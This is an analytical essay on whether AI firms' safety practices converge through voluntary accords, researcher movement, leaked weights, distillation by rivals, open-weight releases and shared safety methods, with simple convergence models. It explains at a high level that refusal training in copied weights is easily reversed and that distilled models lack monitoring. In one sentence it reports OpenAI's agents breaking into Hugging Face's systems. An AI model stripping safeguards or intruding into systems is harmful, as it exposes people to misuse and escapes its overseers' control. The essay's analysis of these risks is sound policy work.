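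Joint commitments are weaker than law but can come sooner. Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had found twelve safety policies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

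The companies that signed the accord set deadlines for it at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. *EUA* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

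Five of the six signatories are in the Index, with scores ranging from 0.65 to 2.66, so common minimum standards could bring xAI much closer to the others. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign. If the accord works, American firms may become more alike in safety practice and differ more from the firms that did not sign.

OpenAI has also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the firm. Zvi's *AI #195* calls them "somewhat embedded", which suggests that they have less access than full team members. Evaluators and auditors could eventually make firms' safety practices easier to compare, since they would see what firms now leave out of their policies. They may also carry standards from one firm to another.

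*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would go further. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This liability would give firms a financial reason to protect people who are not their customers, and competition might then favour some of the precautions it now discourages. Most of the act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

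## Does staff movement make AI firms' safety practice alike?

AI firms constantly hire one another's researchers, who bring habits from their old jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading developers as a "single, tightly connected ecosystem". In the island model, heavy migration between groups soon removes most of their differences. Whether staff movement makes firms' safety practices alike depends on how many people move, who they are, and whether they keep their old habits.

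### How many people move?

The best-known moves are a poor measure of overall staff movement. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 publicly reported moves between seven developers from January 2025 to late August 2026. Meta hired 24 of these people, most of them in June and July 2025. It had brought in Alexandr Wang from the start-up Scale to lead its AI work, and Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer* reports that it was offering nine-figure deals. In 2026, the listed researchers went more often to OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports that Google DeepMind lost two prominent researchers within days in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, went to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic.

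Journalists report some moves between AI firms because the people are famous. A list of these moves leaves out unreported moves and the number of people who stayed, so it can't be used to calculate a turnover rate.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used employment dates on LinkedIn to estimate how long people stay at AI firms. Two years after joining, 80% of recruits were still at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, these firms lose about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of their recruits per year. The figures include staff of every kind, and Meta's figure covers the whole company. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) estimates that twelve large technology companies lose about 9% of their engineers per year.

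AI firms take on many more newcomers by growing than by replacing people who leave. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The number of people in these roles has grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At these rates, even if nobody had left, people who joined in the past year would make up 21% of the technical staff at DeepMind, 49% at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic.

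Much of the movement between these firms has gone in one direction. Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2025, SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to do the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly eleven to one. These ratios don't show how many engineers moved, since eight to one could mean eight engineers one way and one the other, or 800 and 100.

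The sources also disagree about how many people join Anthropic for each one who leaves. Zeki counted 22 in 2025, while a SignalFire figure from the same year, quoted by OODA Loop, is 2.68. If Anthropic's technical staff had grown by 152% in a year at SignalFire's ratio, the number of people leaving would have equalled about 90% of its starting technical staff. That is hard to reconcile with SignalFire's own estimate that four in five recruits stay for two years. The two companies probably counted different people or different periods, so their ratios are only rough guides.

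### How fast would habits converge?

As an invented example, suppose that every year 10% of each firm's staff are newcomers from a common pool who bring average habits and keep them. This is the island model with a migration rate of 10%, so the variance between firms halves in about 3.3 years.

Newcomers may instead adapt to their new employer. If they give up half of the difference between their own habits and the firm's, a 10% share of newcomers has the same effect as a 5% share who don't adapt, and the variance takes 6.8 years to halve. If they give up nine tenths of the difference, the variance takes 34 years to halve.

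When managers make a test compulsory and check that teams run it, newcomers run it whether or not they are used to doing so. Suppose rules account for half of the distance between each firm and the average, and habits for the other half. Staff movement can reduce only the half due to habits. The variance between firms then takes about 8.4 years to halve, and it never falls below a quarter of its original value, because half of each distance remains and the variance depends on the square of that distance.

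| Newcomers per year | What happens to their habits | Years until the variance halves |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | They keep them | 3.3 |
| 10% | They give up half of the difference | 6.8 |
| 10% | They give up nine tenths of it | 34 |
| 10% | They keep them, but rules fix half of each firm's distance from the average | 8.4 |
| 50% | They keep them | 0.5 |
| 50% | They give up nine tenths of the difference | 6.8 |

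The last two rows are closer to OpenAI's recent growth than the first four. If half the staff is new each year, newcomers have to give up nine tenths of the difference between their own practice and the firm's to preserve as much variety between firms as when 10% of staff are new and give up half.

Newcomers may also find it harder to adapt when so many of the people around them are new. In Mesoudi's model, acculturation failed when newcomers made up more than about 50% of a group at each step. But in an office, a step is probably shorter than a year. At Anthropic's rate of growth, each month's arrivals make up only about 7% of the technical staff. If they learn the firm's routines within a few weeks, most of the people the next arrivals meet will already follow those routines.

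It is reasonable to assume that the two fastest-growing firms hire from a common pool. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, ranked the places AI firms hire from. Google and Meta came first and second for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks appeared on both lists. But most of these companies do not compete to build the most advanced models. Unlike migrants in the island model, newcomers would therefore draw the AI firms towards the habits of large software companies, and the average standard of safety practice could rise or fall as the firms became alike.

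AI firms also grow differently from the groups in most models of group selection. A haystack of altruists spreads altruism by sending out more mice, whereas a successful AI firm mostly takes in new people. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% a year for two years, the original staff would make up at most 16% of the total at the end. Success would then dilute the firm's habits unless newcomers shared or adopted them. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission.

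So far, the firms' safety grades show no sign of converging. If newcomers kept average habits and nothing else affected safety practice, growth at these rates would have removed most of the differences between firms within two years. The differences could have lasted because newcomers adapt to their new firm, because management sets the rules, or because careful people choose careful employers. The grades are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

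### Do safety-minded people gather at one firm?

If people choose employers partly by their views on safety, movement can widen the differences between firms. Suppose 60% of one firm's staff and 40% of another's would accept a delay to test a model properly, and newcomers then make up 10% of each firm's staff. If half of the newcomers at each firm would accept the delay, the shares become 59% and 41%. If 80% of the first firm's newcomers and 20% of the second's would accept it, the shares become 62% and 38%, even though the same number of people moved. The gap grows whenever the newcomers differ more between the two firms than the existing staff do.

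Anthropic began with this kind of sorting when former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, reportedly out of concern that OpenAI was scaling up its technology without sufficient safeguards (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, followed in 2024. He gave safety as a reason for leaving and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of it. Andrea Vallone, who had founded OpenAI's research team on model policy, has since made the same move and now reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. The article gives no reason for her move, so counting her as someone who left over safety would be a guess based on her job.

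People also move the other way. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, as its head of preparedness, The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports. He warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI when he took the job. If people who worry about such harm go where they think they are most needed, they will sometimes choose the firm with weaker practice, and sorting will narrow the gap between firms. Catherine Wu, who led product for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also went to OpenAI in 2026. She mentioned OpenAI's reach of more than a billion users, according to Mint's *Who is Cat Wu?*, so her move seems to have had little to do with safety.

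Jacob Coxon researched model training at OpenAI, then moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He resigned in September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI's staff have not taken in how much is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, the two firms still differ in attitude after years of exchanging staff, but competition makes them act more alike than their attitudes would suggest. This comparison is one person's impression. Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported what he said about the danger of AI, but that is separate from his comparison of the firms.

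Some people with strong views resign without moving to a rival they consider safer. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that it was hard to ensure the organisation's principles guided its actions. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. If such people leave the industry, firms may become more alike because each has fewer of them.

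A petition allows a rough comparison of whole workforces. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI firms asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Zvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites Andrew Trask, who divided each firm's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

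An employee of Anthropic was thus five times as likely to sign as one of Google or DeepMind. Yet even at Anthropic nine in ten people had not signed, and only about 2% of the variation in signing was between firms (an F_ST of 0.022). If a safety practice that disadvantages the employees who follow it were distributed in the same way, its benefit to the firm would have to be about 45 times the disadvantage to the employee before competition between firms could spread it. Firms can therefore differ visibly in their staff's views and still differ too little for group selection to have much effect.

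Signing a petition is not a safety practice, and the difference between the firms may not come from sorting. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, which may have encouraged their employees to do the same. Staff might also have adopted these views after joining Anthropic. Sorting and acculturation would both leave more signatories at one firm, so a single count cannot distinguish them.

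### What do people bring with them?

Axios explained after the June departures that the most sought-after researchers bring judgment about which ideas to pursue, experience running very large experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. Hiring them should mainly make firms more alike in what they can build. Wu, for example, knows how to turn a coding tool into a successful product, and OpenAI can use that knowledge without changing how it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

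Firms try hardest to keep this technical knowledge from leaving. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. DeepMind reportedly delayed some strategically sensitive papers by six months to keep competitors from benefiting. According to Zeki, the stricter publishing rules may also have made DeepMind less attractive to researchers. If so, the rules may have encouraged researchers to leave and take their ideas with them.

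DeepMind also reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, and pays their normal salary while they wait. Such a non-compete clause probably slows the spread of technical knowledge more than the spread of habits. A new training method may be out of date after a year, but someone who is used to documenting every test will still know how to do it. In the illustration, a year's delay makes each newcomer arrive later but doesn't change the long-run number of newcomers per year, unless some people decide to stay because of it.

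Economists usually measure the effects of engineers' mobility and non-compete law through patents or productivity, neither of which measures safety. A team that hires from a rival can file more patents without testing its models any more thoroughly.

People are most likely to keep their habits when they change firms together, because a group of former colleagues doesn't have to fit in with a new team as a lone recruit does. They can go on working as before, like migrants who learn mainly from one another. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on the protein-structure model AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, took about 20 OpenAI employees to her start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?*.

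Some recruits have worked for the firm before. Barret Zoph, for example, left OpenAI for Thinking Machines and rejoined OpenAI in 2026. Returning staff already know the firm's routines, so counting every arrival as a newcomer from the common pool overstates the mixing between firms.

The number of movers matters much less when one of them is in charge. Scandinaro was one of thousands of employees at OpenAI, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two of them would work together on changes across the company. If Scandinaro made an Anthropic standard a rule, OpenAI could adopt it without anyone else changing jobs. A migration rate based on headcount would miss nearly all of this effect.

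### Which data would settle the matter?

We lack evidence on what people do before and after they move. Researchers would need personnel records from several firms that show where each recruit came from and which team they joined. They would also need a measure of each team's practice, such as the share of its models that went through the full set of safety tests before release.

One could use these records to compare newcomers with their colleagues on arrival and again a year later. If newcomers already had similar habits when they arrived, people would be choosing firms that suited them. If they arrived with different habits and then adopted their colleagues', acculturation would be keeping the firms different. If they kept their old habits and their new teams picked them up, movement would be making the firms more alike.

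The timing of a change can help show whether recruits caused it. If every team adopts a practice in the week after an order from management, the latest recruits probably had little to do with it, unless one of them wrote the order. Managers may also hire careful people because they have already decided to be more careful, in which case the hiring would not be the cause of the improvement that followed. Non-compete clauses could help to distinguish the managers' decision from the recruit's influence, because they delay the recruit's arrival by a known number of months. One could check whether practice changed when the firm made the offer or only when the person started work.

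## What do leaked weights, copied models and shared methods do to the differences?

A firm loses a researcher when she joins a rival, but it still has its model after a rival copies it. Any number of firms can also use the same copy at once, while a researcher can join only one firm at a time. And a researcher brings her skills and habits together, whereas a firm can copy what makes a rival's model capable and leave out what makes it safe.

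Copying can change the average as well as the differences between groups, because the source loses nothing. Suppose 80% of the teams at one firm and 20% at another test their work thoroughly. If the firms swap a tenth of their teams at random, the shares become 74% and 26%, and the average stays at 50%. If the second firm instead learns the practice from the first and closes a tenth of the gap, its share rises to 26% while the first firm's stays at 80%, and the average rises to 53%.

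For any number of firms, let z be a firm's score on some measure, z_top the highest score, and k the fraction of its distance from the top that each firm makes up in one period. Then

z′ = (1 − k) × z + k × z_top

This is the island model's equation with the best firm in place of the migrant pool. The variance is again multiplied by (1 − k)² each period, but every firm below the top now moves up. If competition instead pulls every firm towards the least careful one, the lowest score replaces z_top and the variance shrinks just as fast. If all nine firms in the AI Safety Index moved halfway to Anthropic's score of 2.66, their average would rise from 1.27 to 1.97. If they moved halfway to Mistral's 0.33, it would fall to 0.80. The standard deviation would halve to 0.4 in both cases.

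### Leaked weights

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has all of the model's capabilities. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta had no way to recall the copies. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of the firm's older models.

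A leak should even out capability faster than other kinds of copying, because the copy is exact and needs no training. But it mainly helps those who are furthest behind. The LLaMA leak helped hobbyists and small laboratories a great deal, but was of little use to a firm that could already train something better. There may also be more leaks than are publicly known, since a firm may not notice that its weights have leaked, or may prefer not to announce it.

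Some safeguards leak along with the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains which ones. Monitoring, filters and bans on abusive users work only while the developer controls access to the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, so a copy starts out with the same refusals, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

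### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Firms routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the method also works on other people's models. In March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model in a small test.

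American developers now accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a large scale, in breach of their terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, allegedly through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A researcher moving to a rival under a non-compete clause might take a year to bring the same knowledge.

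Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a larger campaign, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. It says these helped train three successive versions of the company's Qwen models. Also in September, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, from American models since 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distilling models, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

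Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic also accused, did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot had earlier denied developing its models through distillation.

China's Commerce Ministry responded in more detail after American officials accused Moonshot of copying US models to build Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry said that the accusation had no evidence or legal basis, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably because this would leave little time for copying. But if Anthropic is right about MiniMax,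 a firm can start copying a new model within a day.

Some people outside China also had doubts about the claim that Kimi K3 was distilled. Researchers told the South China Morning Post that evidence of distillation was lacking, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

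I would put more trust in the claim that large-scale querying took place than in any claim about how much it helped.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies describe similar behaviour, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping cheaper rivals, and no court has examined its evidence. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American firms lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation (Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026)).

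It is harder to establish how much capability is transferred by distillation. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own experiments, which used fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. CNAS, a Washington think tank, explains why such gains could compound (CNAS, 2026). In one stage of training, a model gets rewards for solving difficult problems. A model that has already learned from a stronger one can solve more of them, so it learns from harder examples.

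Anthropic also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. But if Moonshot did copy Claude to make Kimi K3, the copying seems not to have transferred all of Claude's abilities. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, although it set a new record for open models.

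### What happens to the safeguards?

In February, Anthropic said distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and by September it said the safeguards do not transfer. Tests of Chinese open models are consistent with this. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing.

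These results show that the models had weak safeguards against cyber misuse, but not that copying was the reason. A developer can add its own safeguards to a distilled model. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write politically acceptable answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own models would avoid censored topics. So developers control what a copied model says when they have a strong reason to. The developers of the tested models either lacked a strong reason to block help with cyber-attacks or had not managed to block it.

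| Channel | Capability | Refusals trained into the model | Monitoring, filters and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked or stolen weights | All of it | Included, but often easy to reverse | Not included |
| Distillation | Part of it | Only if the copier trains for them | Not included |
| Open-weight release | All of it | Included, but often easy to reverse | Each host has to provide its own |
| Published safety method | Sometimes a little | The recipe, which others must apply | The design, which others must build |
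| Joint evaluation | Usually none | Knowledge of where they fail | Knowledge of where they fail, if tested |

Closed models can also be misused. Anthropic's September report describes spies, criminals and propagandists who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic could see what they were doing and ban their accounts, which a developer cannot do with a copy running on someone else's computers.

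### How far behind are open models?

When a firm openly releases a model's weights, the model's capability becomes available to everyone, so the time open models take to match closed ones roughly measures how fast differences in capability shrink. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, it took the best open model on each day and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must instead have the higher score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

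AISI measured only cyber capabilities. On narrow tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second result less because it comes from fewer tests. The overall lag of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the lag has not necessarily grown since July.

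| Source of the estimate | Capabilities covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The general figure is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading firms also don't release some of their best models, and Epoch AI can only measure models with enough published results.

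We can convert Epoch AI's figures into a rate comparable to a migration rate. Open models were 8 points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The best closed models were therefore gaining roughly one point per month, and open models had to gain as much to stay 8 points behind. If all of that gain came from copying, open models were making up about an eighth of the gap each month. At that rate, the variance between the two would halve in under three months if closed models stopped improving. In the invented example of staff movement, with 10% newcomers a year, halving the variance took 3.3 years.

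The rate of an eighth is an upper limit, because open developers also do their own research. Even a quarter of that rate would halve the variance in about 11 months. Differences in capability therefore probably shrink much faster than differences in habits, but the capability gap persists because the leading developers keep improving.

### Sharing safety methods on purpose

Firms can also choose to make each other safer by publishing safety methods, but this can spread capability too. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, so that AI systems could pursue goals that are hard to write down. AI firms later used the method to teach chatbots to decline harmful requests, but it also made chatbots much more useful and helped turn them into a business.

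Safety policies have spread in a similar way. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But firms with similar policies can still have very different safety grades, as Anthropic and Meta do. Following a policy takes staff, time and money, even though a firm can copy the document in a week.

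Joint evaluations may have more effect on practice because they expose specific weaknesses. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models, when unsure, declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one factual test, while its own reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes.

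Each firm learned about faults that its own tests might have missed, without giving its rival any weights. But the exercise alone did not make either firm's models safer, because someone still had to fix the faults. Any later improvement could also have had other causes.

The Frontier Model Forum gives firms a more permanent way to share. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025, members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These firms are all American, so, as with the White House accord, Chinese firms could fall further behind in safety. Publishing a method avoids this problem, but a detailed account of how a safeguard fails may help attackers more than it helps other developers.

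Firms also have a selfish reason to share information about distillation. Anthropic says its new defences cut the amount of data distillers could collect by 90–99%. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, anonymous sources say that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but no public technical evidence confirms this. If so, Anthropic's defences pushed the problem onto OpenAI. Anthropic already shares technical signs of distillation with other AI firms, and the US agencies recommend that all AI firms do so.

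### Does copying cancel a careful firm's lead?

Suppose two firms of equal size have safety scores of 3 and 1, and the careful one has the better model and grows 20% more in one period. As calculated earlier, the size-weighted average score rises from 2 to about 2.09. If the careless firm copies the model and halves the growth advantage, the average rises only to 2.05. If copying removes the advantage altogether, the average stays at 2.

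Copied capability makes firms more alike in growth, but not necessarily in safety practice. In this example, neither firm's safety score has changed, but competition no longer favours the careful firm because the two firms' growth is more alike. Altruists had the same problem on patches of fixed size, where groups could differ greatly and still leave equal numbers of descendants.

Now suppose the careful firm shares a method that raises its rival's safety score from 1 to 2. The average immediately rises to 2.5. Competition then has a smaller difference to act on, so another 20% growth advantage adds 0.045 to the average instead of 0.09. But without sharing, competition would have taken about six periods to raise the average to 2.5. In this example, anyone who cares about the average should want the firm to share.

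| Starting from safety scores of 3 and 1 | Scores afterwards | Average after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm grows 20% more | 3 and 1 | 2.09 |
| Copying halves its growth advantage | 3 and 1 | 2.05 |
| Copying removes its growth advantage | 3 and 1 | 2.00 |
| It shares a method and still grows 20% more | 3 and 2 | 2.55 |

The firm itself may disagree if customers pay for the method's results. A defence against prompt injection, for example, stops being a selling point once rivals have it too. The firm has less to lose by sharing a safeguard that mainly protects outsiders, such as one against biological weapons. Sharing may also make such safeguards easier to keep. In the earlier example, the overall share of a practice that slows a firm's growth and benefits only outsiders fell from 50% to 49.1% in one period. If a shared method halves the slowdown, the share falls only to 49.5%.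 So firms have the most reason to share the safeguards that competition encourages least.

Whether copying hurts careful firms also depends on who is ahead. At present, the alleged copying is mainly of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two firms with the highest safety grades, by firms with much lower grades or none. If a careless firm had the best model, copying could instead help careful rivals catch up. If a careful firm's lead has nothing to do with its safety practice, copying only removes a chance correlation between the two.

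A lead can also give a developer time for testing. If rivals need four months to match a model, its developer can delay the release by almost four months and still be first. Distillation shortens the period after release when the developer can profit from the model, but it can't begin until outsiders can use the model. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Distillation may therefore discourage long testing less than one would expect. Stolen weights would discourage it more, because a rival could have the model while its developer was still testing it.

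### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Open models have benefits that closed ones can't fully match. Users can run them privately, adapt them and keep using them after the developer stops supporting them. They are also often cheaper. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long cyber test with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and estimated the price at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models did not always get as far in the test, so the saving partly reflects weaker performance. Open weights also help outside researchers, including a team at AISI, do safety research that requires looking inside a model.

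The best practical example comes from Hugging Face, which hosts open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, thinks this is overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

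A demonstration that Epoch AI published in October supports Papadatos. For six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. This shows what an attacker could do, but not how often attackers succeed against real users. The simulated networks in AISI's tests also had no active defenders. Still, Hugging Face's experience shows only that open models can help defenders, not that they help defenders more than attackers.

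The strongest reason for caution is that a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later, but an open release can't be undone. AISI treats the lag between open and closed models as time for defenders to find and repair weaknesses using the best closed systems. This supports releasing most models openly and holding back those with dangerous capabilities until defences have improved.

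But waiting works only if every developer with a similar model waits. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly excludes open models. If nine developers hold back a dangerous model and a tenth releases its own, everyone has the capability, even though the developers were very careful on average. For irreversible releases, the least careful developer matters more than the average that the Price equation describes.
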